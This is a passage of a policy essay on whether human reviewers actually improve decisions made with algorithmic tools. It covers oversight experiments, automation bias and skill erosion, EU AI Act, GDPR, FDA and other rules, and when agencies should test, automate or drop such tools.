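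Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. That would save money, but an office with a perfect checklist and inattentive staff would pass without an experiment. It would make more sense to base the decision to run one on the stakes. A checklist is a good first filter because a missing item can be reason enough to stop. If officers lack the authority to change a decision, no experiment is needed to show that they can't correct errors. Where a missed error could deprive someone of their income or liberty, an experiment should follow even when the checklist is complete.

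### Why a good result may not last

Staff may behave differently once others can see how much they rely on the tool. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork to sort images. They answered, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. An evaluator would help decide who got a better-paid second job. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, and others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

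When their reliance was visible rather than private, workers switched answers in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They had not become more selective about which recommendations to follow. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those were no more accurate. All of them knew that the evaluator had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task.

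Workers had reason to worry that accepting AI recommendations would count against them. When Almog later had returning workers rate each other, they marked someone down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer, even though the raters' pay depended only on the accuracy of the person they rated.

Green's monitoring plan would make reliance visible in this way. If an agency tests staff in private and then publishes each officer's override rate, it may get worse decisions than the test predicted. In other jobs the pressure may have the opposite effect, as it seems to have had on the bail judges facing re-election. An agency should therefore keep the same records during the test as in normal work, and show them to the same people.

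Workload can also distort a test's results. An officer who checks every file when she has 20 claims and a quiet room may stop doing so when she has 80 claims and a target to meet. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. At least part of the test should cover a full shift with a normal caseload, and the office should compare correction rates in the first and last hours to see whether attention fades.

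Oversight needs to be tested again after any substantial change to the tool, because a new version may fail in places where staff have learned to trust the old one. Under READY, an organisation that changes the agent or its software has to rerun and requalify the agent. If only the target or the cost of review changes, the organisation can recalculate from the old results. READY's rules concern the agent, but new reviewers can matter as much as a new model. Langer and colleagues list staff changes alongside updates as possible reasons to retest, and say that how often to retest is an open problem. An agency could keep a set of test claims for retesting, as long as it replaces some before officers learn the answers.

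The slowest change may be in the staff. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. The AI points out possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI. In the three months before the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

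This may mean that doctors who get used to the AI look less carefully without it. But the study did not randomly assign procedures to the two periods, so different patients, the season or an existing trend could explain some of the difference. The review found no other direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians. One study in one country justifies checking for the effect but not assuming it.

If skills do fade, comparing officers' accuracy with and without the tool becomes misleading. Suppose that when the office first tested its benefits officers, they got 80% of claims right alone and 88% with the tool. Three years later, they still get 88% right with it but only 75% without it. The tool's apparent benefit has grown from 8 percentage points to 13, although decisions made with it are no more accurate than before. The office should therefore keep its original figure for unaided officers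 and compare later results with both that figure and a new one.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. In the benefits office, handling a few claims each month without AI would help officers keep their skills. If the office rechecked those claims, it could also see whether officers were losing their skills.

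## Do laws and regulators require this evidence?

Most laws on automated decisions require a person to take part, and some also require that person to be competent and free to change the result. Very few require proof that the person and the algorithm make better decisions together. Green surveyed 41 policies and found none that required such an evaluation before deployment. The clearest exception is a US rule for software that marks suspicious areas on medical images.

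| Rule | What it requires of the person | Does it require proof that joint decisions are better? |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Meaningful involvement, if the organisation wants to avoid the limits on automated decisions | No |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Competence, training, authority and support | Not explicitly |
| US rule for software that marks medical images | A clinician still reads the image | Yes |
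| Canada's directive for federal agencies | A human final decision when the impact is high | No |
| UK data law of 2025 | Meaningful involvement, if the organisation wants to avoid the duties on automated decisions | No |
| US federal memorandum of 2025 | Training and oversight for high-impact uses | Testing before use, but not specifically of joint decisions |

### "Meaningful" involvement under the GDPR

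Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

The word "meaningful" comes from guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. The guidelines require more than a token reviewer. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider all the relevant data.

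The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA calculated credit scores but left lending decisions to banks, so it argued that it made no decisions itself. The court held that producing a score can be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Both the guidelines and the judgment concern how much the person depends on the algorithm, not how good the results are. An officer who overrides a good tool at random is clearly not just following it, but she makes the results worse. Another officer might read every file, agree with an excellent tool nearly every time, and appear to be approving its outputs without checking them.

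The wording of Article 22 may also change. The European Commission has proposed rewriting it as part of a wider simplification of data protection law, and the Council has agreed its position on that package, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit, education, policing and the courts. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as Arthur Cox explains, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for.

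The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to put in place.

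The article mentions automation bias, but only requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware" of it. A warning in the manual might be enough to comply, even though the bias can persist after training.

Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person rejects 30% of wrong matches and 5% of right ones, and their errors are unrelated, together they would stop 51% of wrong matches and about 10% of right ones. The second check adds less if the same lookalikes fool both people. The deployer doesn't have to measure any of this. EU or national law can also waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of the worst damage.

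Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The deployer must also monitor the system as the provider instructs and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that normal use may create a serious enough risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend the system.

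This last duty could discourage testing, because an agency has less to report if it never checks whether its staff catch a tool's errors. If it finds that they miss most errors, it may have to report the problem and stop using the tool.

### Accuracy duties and the missing test

Article 15 requires the system itself to be accurate. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, explains that accuracy must be appropriate and consistent throughout the system's life, and that the provider must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The provider of the invented benefits tool could declare 90%, but a buyer would not learn from this that its officers are only 88.5% accurate when they use the tool.

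The Act arguably already requires a test of the officers and the tool together. Article 9 requires providers to test that high-risk systems comply with the Act's requirements, including Article 14's requirement that people can oversee the system effectively. If "effectively" means that overseers catch errors, only a test with people could demonstrate compliance. But a provider could read Article 14 as a design requirement, and test only whether the display shows the right information and the stop button works. The Act doesn't specify which reading is correct. Providers assess their own compliance for most of the listed high-risk uses, so their reading will often prevail unless a regulator challenges it.

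### Later dates and unfinished standards

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, so a welfare agency could use an older tool until then without meeting these duties.

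The amendment also weakened a separate duty on training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, and now only have to take measures to support the development of that literacy.

The deadlines were delayed partly because technical standards were late. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed, and companies shouldn't expect another extension if the standards are late again.

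The standards could settle what "effectively" means in practice. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight as one of ten areas for which the Commission has requested harmonised standards. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, regulators must presume that a system following it meets the corresponding legal requirement, unless public authorities prove that it doesn't.

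This is almost the opposite of Green's proposal, which puts the burden on the agency that wants to use the tool. The presumption will at least rest on evidence if the oversight standard requires experiments with realistic users. But if the standard requires only training records and a stop button, a provider could benefit from the presumption without showing that anyone catches errors.

According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft human oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, came out in August 2026 and was open for public comment in Germany until 7 October. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and not specific to any sector. A standard that general is unlikely to set a pass mark for, say, welfare officers reviewing fraud flags.

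Arthur Cox reports that by early December 2026 the Official Journal had listed only one harmonised standard for the AI Act, on providers' quality management systems. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that takes part in the drafting, expects the rest by early 2027. In *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026), it complains that company representatives dominate the committees and that civil society is "barely there". The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has since asked the Commission for more openness, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

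Official guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk. The Commission aims to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded. The amended Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26. Those guidelines would be an obvious place to say whether a provider or deployer has to test people with the system. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has already published a guideline on Article 14.

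### Walter's proposal for mandatory tests

Before the EU adopted the Act, Johannes Walter of the economic research institute ZEW called for mandatory testing of human oversight. In *Human Oversight Done Right*, Walter (2023) proposed testing it for every high-risk use as part of the conformity assessment, the procedure that checks whether a system meets the law. The test would determine whether people can judge the quality of the algorithm's advice and overrule it when necessary. Walter argued that the Act should limit or prohibit human oversight that fails, for example because it makes harmful decisions worse or introduces new bias.

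Walter treats judging advice and correcting it as separate skills because of an experiment he ran with Biermann and Horton. A simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants notice the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both their detection of the bias and their decisions. He therefore wanted the tests to include feedback where possible.

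An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine made a similar proposal but specified randomised controlled trials. It began with the self-driving car that hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted its operator to take over only 0.2 seconds before the collision. A realistic trial might have revealed that operators stopped paying attention, even if a checklist recorded that the car had an operator with working controls.

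The final Act doesn't include Walter's test, but it does mention automation bias. The Commission's original proposal did too, so Walter went too far in claiming that the draft didn't address human error.

His simplest version of the test also omits a comparison with people working alone. It compares outcomes under human oversight with what would have happened without human intervention, so it only compares the joint decision with the algorithm alone. The skilled officers described earlier, whose agency gave them a cheap, inaccurate tool, would easily pass because they fixed far more of its answers than they spoiled, but the agency would have done better without the tool. The test could show that oversight works, but not that the tool improves decisions, which Green also requires.

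Langer and colleagues raise several difficulties that apply to Walter's proposal, though they weren't responding to it. Experiments are costly, results from one setting may not apply to another, and they warn that uncertainty about compliance could discourage small businesses from using AI. But they point out that without concrete, testable standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant". An organisation could always defend its arrangement afterwards as the best available.

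Perhaps the hardest practical problem is deciding who should run the test. The provider has to show compliance before selling the system, when it may not know who will use it. The deployer knows its staff but often can't change the software. The provider could test the system with typical users, and the deployer could then run a smaller test with its own staff. This would cost more than a single test, but neither organisation can supply all the evidence alone.

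### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already requires evidence of how people and software perform together for one type of medical device. Its 2020 rule on medical image analyzers covers software that marks possible abnormalities for a clinician to examine, such as signs of breast cancer, lung nodules or tooth decay. The manufacturer must describe how the software performs alone and also show that it helps clinicians read images more accurately for the patients it is meant for.

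The usual way to show this is a reader study. Several radiologists read the same set of scans with and without the software. They may read each scan twice, several weeks apart so that they are less likely to remember it, or give one reading before seeing the software's marks and another afterwards. The researchers know from biopsies, later check-ups or expert panels which patients had the disease, so they can compare how well the radiologists did with and without the software, often using the AUC.

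The analysis has to allow for differences between both radiologists and scans. Researchers call the design multi-reader, multi-case for this reason.

A reader study can show augmentation, but it doesn't have to show synergy or good error correction. As with Gemini's help, radiologists could improve on average while missing more of the cancers the software fails to mark.

Reader studies also include a much higher share of cancers than ordinary screening does. If 5 in 1,000 screened women have cancer, a set of scans with that share would need 20,000 scans to include 100 cancers, and no radiologist will read that many for a study. Readers may search more carefully than usual when cancers are this common.

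Older software of this kind shows why performance after approval also needs checking. The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms in 1998, and many American clinics later adopted the technology. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with such software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and correctly cleared about the same share of healthy women. The study found no sign that the software improved accuracy, though it wasn't randomised and today's systems are much better.

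The FDA's requirement also has several exemptions and gaps:

- The image analyzer rule allows different kinds of performance testing, so a manufacturer may not need a new reader study for every product or update.
- For triage software, which moves urgent scans up the radiologist's queue, the manufacturer has to show effective triage and not better reading.
- Some software that advises clinicians isn't legally a medical device at all. Under a 2016 law, this can apply if the software doesn't analyse medical images and the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

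The last exemption resembles the policies Green criticises. The clinician's ability to review a recommendation helps exempt the software from device regulation, but the manufacturer doesn't have to test whether clinicians would notice a wrong recommendation.

Another principle covers more products but is weaker. In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is to focus on the performance of the human-AI team, not just the model. This is good advice for developers, but it doesn't set a required test or a pass mark.

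Such evidence is easier to require in medicine than in courts or welfare offices. A biopsy often shows whether the software was right, and a manufacturer can spread the cost of a study over many hospitals. A county that builds its own child protection tool must pay for the whole test, and it also faces the selective labels problem. Even so, the FDA's rule shows that a regulator can require evidence about people using a tool before research settles whether oversight works in general.

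### Canada and the UK

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal agencies to complete a questionnaire before using a system, to place the system at one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision, and staff need more training than at the lower levels. Agencies must also check their systems for bias, monitor outcomes after launch and publish information on how effective the systems are.

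These duties, especially the monitoring, could produce useful evidence. But whether a human must make the final decision depends on the impact level, not on evidence that a human would improve the result. An agency could learn that a system meets its programme's goals without learning whether staff correct any of the system's errors, or whether they made better decisions before the system arrived.

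The UK changed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, and lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful. It also makes automated decisions easier to use, unless they rely on sensitive data such as health records. In return, people have the right to be given information about the decision, comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

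This gives organisations less reason to add a token reviewer, since they can now automate many decisions openly. It also means more of the human review happens only after a complaint.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office has long warned against rubber-stamping, and it has come closer than most data protection regulators to recommending a test for it. It has suggested "mystery shopping" exercises, in which an organisation gives reviewers misleading data to see whether they disagree with the AI. This is a form of planted error, but the ICO only suggests it, and the exercise would also need to include correct outputs.

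### Public agencies in the United States

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. It defined AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. For these uses, agencies had to carry out an impact assessment, train staff, provide suitable human oversight and monitor the system. They also had to run tests before deployment that reflected expected real-world results.

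An agency could reasonably conclude that real-world results include what its staff do with the output, and therefore test staff and the algorithm together. But the memorandum didn't explicitly require agencies to compare the results with those of staff working alone, or to measure how many errors staff catch. Agencies could also waive the requirements in some circumstances.

The memorandum doesn't cover county child protection agencies or state courts such as the one that sentenced Loomis. Those depend on state law, which varies. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) lists Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among the states building stronger rules for public agencies through inventories of AI systems, impact assessments and human review.

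Spatola considers this real progress but warns that policymakers may "confuse human presence with human judgment". He reports that in his research, assistance designed to give people direct answers was associated with greater reliance over time. People who had come to rely on the system were less able to detect even obvious errors in its later guidance. A test on an official's first day with a tool could therefore overestimate how well she will oversee it a year later.

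He recommends that governments test whether users can detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, check whether careful review is realistic under time pressure, and monitor over-reliance after deployment. A state could add these tests to the impact assessments it already requires. Agencies would then have to show what their reviewers can do before naming them as a safeguard.

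## If the evidence is missing or negative, what should change?

If the benefits office tests its fraud tool and the results are disappointing, it could go back to officers working alone, let the tool decide alone, change what each does, or keep the arrangement for reasons other than accuracy. To choose, it needs to know how well the officers and the tool do separately, as these invented results show.

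| Officers alone | Tool alone | Officers with the tool | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 88% | Drop the tool, because officers do better without it |
| 80% | 90% | 88% | Keep the tool, and either automate or give officers a different task |
| 80% | 80% | 76% | Redesign the work or separate the two, because each does better alone |
| 80% | Not tested | 80% | Test the tool alone before deciding |

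The results of a small test may fit more than one row. With 330 claims, the margin of error on 88% is about 3.5 points either way, so the office couldn't tell whether its officers were lowering the tool's accuracy. An office that has run no test has no evidence against the tool or the officers, but it also has no grounds for promising claimants that the officers protect them.

The case for dropping the algorithm is strongest when staff do as well without it, or when it needs constant correction. Green thinks that if policymakers would trust an algorithm only with many human overrides, they should improve it, and stop using it if they can't improve it enough. The case for automation is strongest when the algorithm is clearly more accurate, the office can check its results, and officers introduce more errors than they correct.

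Redesign is attractive when people and the algorithm both have something to contribute but the current arrangement wastes it. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, argue that people should concentrate on specifying tasks, verifying results and overseeing the system. They admit that this shift appears in experiments but so far barely in labour-market data. The Swedish screening trial is an encouraging practical example, since the AI helped decide how many radiologists read each scan. But a redesigned arrangement is untested, and an office could keep a failing tool for years by announcing one redesign after another. It should therefore set a date by which the new version has to pass a test.

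### Green's table

Green thinks no evidence could justify police facial recognition or predictive policing. He wants governments to ban both because he considers them unjust however accurate they are. Better human oversight could make matters worse by making it easier for agencies to defend tools they shouldn't have.

For other uses, he considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. A decision needs little discretion if a rule settles it in advance, and a lot if officials must balance vague or conflicting goals in cases that are hard to classify beforehand. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) illustrates the difference with driving. A 50-mile-per-hour speed limit is a rule, whereas an instruction to drive reasonably is a standard that leaves room for unexpected facts.

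| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm involved only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm makes most or all of the decisions | People decide, with the algorithm involved only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit |

A case that Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil fits the top left cell. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, did not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Someone discovered the mistake only by investigating the result. Checking whether information about an applicant is correct takes little discretion, but this tool did it badly. People should therefore decide by default, though a similar tool might help them if tests showed that it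 found useful records without misleading them.

Sentencing with COMPAS, as in the *Loomis* case, belongs in the top right. A judge has to weigh punishment, public safety and the offender's circumstances, and Wisconsin had not finished validating the tool on its own population. Green would leave such decisions to people alone, but without giving judges unlimited discretion, since there are other ways to constrain officials.

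For the bottom left, Huq describes a highly effective tool that the city of Flint, Michigan, used to find defective water pipes. Whether a pipe is defective is a factual question that can be answered by digging it up. Green would let an algorithm like this make most or all of the decisions. People could supervise it, but he warns that too much human involvement might make them worse.

The bottom right cell is the least intuitive, because the default is to keep even a trustworthy algorithm out of the decision. In child protection, for example, a score may predict very well whether the authorities will remove a child from home, but staff also have to decide whether an investigation would help the family and whether the law requires one. A good prediction can still make decisions slightly worse, as in Green and Chen's loan experiment, so the agency needs evidence about the decisions themselves.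 The Colorado trial supplied some, so a county like the one in the trial has a reason to depart from the default.

The table is less helpful when people disagree about how much discretion a decision needs. Huq lists bail among the decisions that machines could plausibly make, because it depends on a prediction. Green would keep algorithms out of decisions that balance a prediction against other considerations, and a bail judge has to balance risk against liberty. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees with a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. Judges may therefore use less discretion in practice than the law allows. That doesn't prove they need so little, because a simple rule can match most decisions and still fail in the unusual cases where judgment matters. The same paper gives errors in the data and unusual facts as reasons to let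 judges override an algorithm.

### Better than what?

Green's table doesn't settle how good the joint decisions have to be. One view is that a tool is worth adopting if it leads to better decisions than officials make now. *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), an article in the *Duke Law Journal*, argues that government already runs on the algorithms implicit in human decision-making, which are arguably more complex and easier to abuse than digital ones. If so, it would be unfair to reject a tool for being biased or hard to understand without asking whether officials are any better.

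The opposing view is that if the algorithm alone would do better still, the agency has to justify the person's role, because otherwise it is choosing to make avoidable mistakes.

Both views are right in the running example, where officers get 80% of claims right alone, the tool 90% and the two together 88%. In an office that decides 10,000 claims a year, giving officers the tool prevents 800 mistakes, so there is good reason to introduce it. Automating the decisions would prevent another 200, which is a good reason to question the officers' role once the tool is there. Disputes start when someone uses one figure to answer both questions, for instance by defending the officers' role because there were more mistakes before the tool arrived.

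If the law requires a human decision, a caseworker can't choose the 90% option. A legislature could allow it by changing the law, and should consider the 200 mistakes when deciding whether to do so.

Today's decisions can also be too low a bar for judging the joint decisions. Officers may get only 80% right because they have six minutes for each claim. If the money for the tool could instead pay for enough staff to raise that to 89%, hiring would produce more accurate decisions than officers make with the tool.

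Agencies can also change how they compare a tool with their staff to suit the audience. Green describes how Austria's public employment service promoted a tool for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, then responded to public concern by calling it only a "second opinion" that staff would review. The agency has to explain what staff review adds if the tool is better than the staff, or why it bought the tool if it isn't.

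### The case for letting the algorithm decide

Huq argues in detail against a general right to a human decision. He accepts that Catherine Taylor suffered a real harm, but says one person's rescue is a poor basis for policy. A human check also creates new errors, which are harder to notice because no one person's story shows them.

Huq's main example is American federal sentencing. Starting in 2005, the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from the sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply and almost doubled in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq also cites studies in which probation officers made a risk tool less accurate by overriding it.

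The sentencing example is weaker evidence than the probation studies. The guidelines set punishments rather than predicting anything, so a departure from them isn't necessarily an error. Huq considers whether judges were responding to relevant differences between offenders, but doubts it. His broader conclusion, that human review generally seems to raise error rates, is also harder to defend now. The Dane County judge made fewer errors than the formula would have in predicting violent crime, and staff in Allegheny County avoided the effects of many scores that were too low.

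Huq also objects to a narrower right that lets only people who lose out ask for a human review. Suppose the fraud tool refuses 200 of 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. Of the 50 people wrongly refused, 20 appeal, and so do 30 of the 150 people correctly refused. If the reviewer grants 14 of the 20 valid appeals and 6 of the 30 invalid ones, there are 8 fewer errors than with no appeals. If she grants 15 of the invalid ones instead, there is one more error than with no appeals. In either case, 30 of the people wrongly refused never appeal. Huq expects wealth and education to influence who appeals.

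These figures give wrongful payments and wrongful refusals equal weight. If losing a benefit you need is twice as bad as the state paying someone who doesn't qualify, correcting 14 refusals makes up for 28 wrongful payments, and the appeals are worthwhile even with the careless reviewer. Huq is right that appeals have drawbacks, but whether they are worthwhile depends on the reviewer's error rates and on how one weighs the two mistakes.

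He tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, he means that the tool doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets the usual industry standards. He would rather have agencies audit the whole system than correct individual results, because an error in the data or design affects everyone in the same position. An office that automates would then still need people to recheck random samples of decisions and repair the tool.

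Huq rules out machine decisions where there is too little data, where nobody can measure the outcome properly, and where the decision has an ethical element. These limits put his position closer to Green's than the titles of their papers suggest. Both could accept an algorithm for Flint's pipes, and both would want a person to decide what someone deserves.

### What a person offers besides accuracy

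An agency might accept 20 extra mistakes per 1,000 claims if the officer provides something else of value. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) quotes Plato's comparison of two ways to practise medicine. One doctor learns from the patient, explains the illness and prescribes nothing without consent. Plato's speakers prefer this doctor to one who does none of this and makes the patient more hostile. Even if both cured the same number of people, most of us would see a difference in how they treated their patients.

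Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can provide what he calls individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019), he explains that improving a model doesn't stop it from generalising. Even a model that treats similar people alike gives the same result to everyone whose recorded features match. Adding features makes these groups smaller, but the model still treats each person as a member of a group.

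Some of the public share this concern. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran three experiments on people's perceptions of justice in algorithmic decisions. Participants' worries included arbitrary treatment, generalisation and indignity. *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, a study of human oversight in EU policy, adds that a human decision-maker can bring proportionality and common sense to the law, prevent gross miscarriages of justice and make people feel heard.

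Huq replies that human decisions often lack these qualities. An official who ranks a welfare claimant in a few minutes may be more humiliating than a machine that passes no personal judgment. Officials generalise too, and the state makes many decisions without giving reasons. These are good objections to a right that covers every decision, but individual consideration may still have value when officials provide it. Binns can accept that many officials don't.

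Binns raises the difficulty that human judgment may be spread unevenly. If officers look closely at only some claims, only those claimants receive individual justice. An appeals system has the same problem, because it gives individual attention only to those who appeal.

In criminal justice, courts may have to stop using the algorithm, even with a person overseeing it. Sabera, in *Beyond “Fairness”*, argues that tools such as COMPAS infringe a right to be treated as an individual, and that making them fairer or more accurate doesn't remove the objection. She relies on negative retributivism, the view that the state must not punish people more than they deserve. If a prediction drawn from other people's behaviour has no place in sentencing, it is hard to see how a judge's review could make it acceptable, and the court would have to drop the score.

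### How to test these claims

An office that keeps officers for these reasons must still show that they provide what it claims, which requires a different kind of test.

| What the office claims | A possible test | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Officers answer for decisions | Ask officers to explain refusals whose real causes the testers know | The explanation leaves out the real cause |
| Claimants can contest decisions | Submit test complaints, some with valid new evidence and some without | Valid evidence rarely changes the result, or takes months to do so |
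| Officers consider each person individually | Give officers pairs of claims with the same score, where one includes a relevant fact the tool ignores | Both claims get the same result |

In the third test, the relevant fact might be that a claimant missed a deadline because she was in hospital. The testers should also include pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the claimant's name. An officer who treats the claims in such a pair differently is responding to the person, but to a detail that should not affect the decision.

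All three tests depend on the officer having some influence over the outcome. An officer with no power to change a refusal can pass on an explanation, but can't act on anything the claimant says in reply. If she is kind, the claimant might still leave feeling heard, and a satisfaction survey would count that as a success even though the complaint had no chance. Surveys are also a weak test because the answers may depend on what people have to compare an explanation with. Binns and colleagues found that the style of an explanation affected how just a decision seemed mainly when participants saw several styles.

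Pretending that an officer has control can also do harm. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* warns that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than a clear absence of it. A claimant who wrongly believes an officer has considered her case may give up, when she might have looked for help elsewhere had she known that a machine decided it.

Even if the officers pass, the office should ask whether it could get the same benefit with fewer mistakes. It might let the tool decide and appoint a named official to explain the results and hear complaints. Someone would then be answerable for decisions, and claimants could contest them, without the 20 extra mistakes per 1,000, though handling complaints would introduce some errors. This arrangement would not give every claimant individual consideration before the decision, so an office that values this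 has to keep officers involved earlier and accept the extra mistakes.

### The cost of waiting

Testing takes time, and people continue to suffer from the old decisions while it goes on. Giving up a good tool can also do harm. According to Huq, Flint stopped using its pipe-finding tool in 2018 under pressure from the community and went back to human decisions, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

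The objection is strongest when the tool is very likely to help. Suppose the benefits office can either adopt its tool now or spend six months testing it first. If the tool works as in the running example, it prevents 800 mistakes a year, so the delay costs 400. But if this office's officers are the more skilled ones and the tool is the cheap one, adopting it adds 200 mistakes a year, or 1,000 over five years. Let q be the probability that the tool helps. If the test would give the right answer, and the office would otherwise keep the tool for five years, then testing first is better when:

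400q < 1,000(1 − q)

On these figures, testing first is better if q is below about 71%, so an office that is 90% sure its tool will help should adopt it at once, and one that is 60% sure should test it. The office might discover a bad tool before five years are up, which would strengthen the case for adopting it now. But without a comparison group, it could easily miss 20 extra mistakes in every 1,000 claims.

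If the office runs a pilot, using the tool for a random half of its claims during the six months, a good tool prevents 200 of the 400 mistakes, and a bad one adds only 50. The pilot is better than immediate adoption unless the office is more than about 83% sure that the tool will help.

A quick check may be enough when little is at stake, as with a tool that sorts routine letters. For decisions about jail or the loss of a home, six months of testing is short compared with the years the agency is likely to use the tool.

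An agency can also start with a limited use. The benefits office might let the tool approve claims immediately but send every claim it would refuse to an officer, who decides without seeing the tool's answer. Honest claimants would get their money sooner, and the office would build up a set of independent decisions to compare with the tool's refusals. It would still need to recheck a sample of the approvals, because some would be wrong.

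### Who carries the risk in the meantime

Under this limited use, the tool's mistakes mostly cost the office money, but if the tool could also refuse claims, its mistakes would cost claimants their income. That is a good reason to prefer the limited use until the evidence is in, since the office chose the tool and can absorb a loss much more easily than a family can. For the same reason, an office that uses an untested tool to cut payments should keep paying anyone who contests the result until an officer has examined the claim from scratch. Michigan did nearly the opposite with MIDAS when it began taking money from people who hadn't seen the questionnaire.

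Huq argues that a mistake alone doesn't wrong anyone, because every system makes some, and that we should ask instead whether the system was flawed. An agency that never tested its tool can't answer that question, which gives the person affected by the decision a stronger complaint. He also notes that agencies may have a financial incentive to keep poor records. If an agency had to pay for wrongful refusals, it would have a reason to find them.

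An agency can't always take on the risk of a trial itself. In child protection, a mistake can put a family through a needless investigation or leave a child in danger, and the county can't bear either harm for them. The best it can do is keep the trial short, watch for serious harm and decide in advance what result would end it. Refusing to run a trial doesn't avoid the risk, because staff already make both kinds of mistake.

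Because some people will bear this risk whatever the agency does, Green wants the public or an elected body to approve the agency's case before the agency uses the tool. He points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use. The city council discusses the report at a public meeting before accepting or rejecting the proposal. A council is well placed to decide how many extra mistakes to accept in order to have a person make the decision, but less well placed to judge whether a tool works. Flint, for example, gave up a good tool under public pressure. The council should therefore have the results for officers alone, the tool alone and the two together before it votes.
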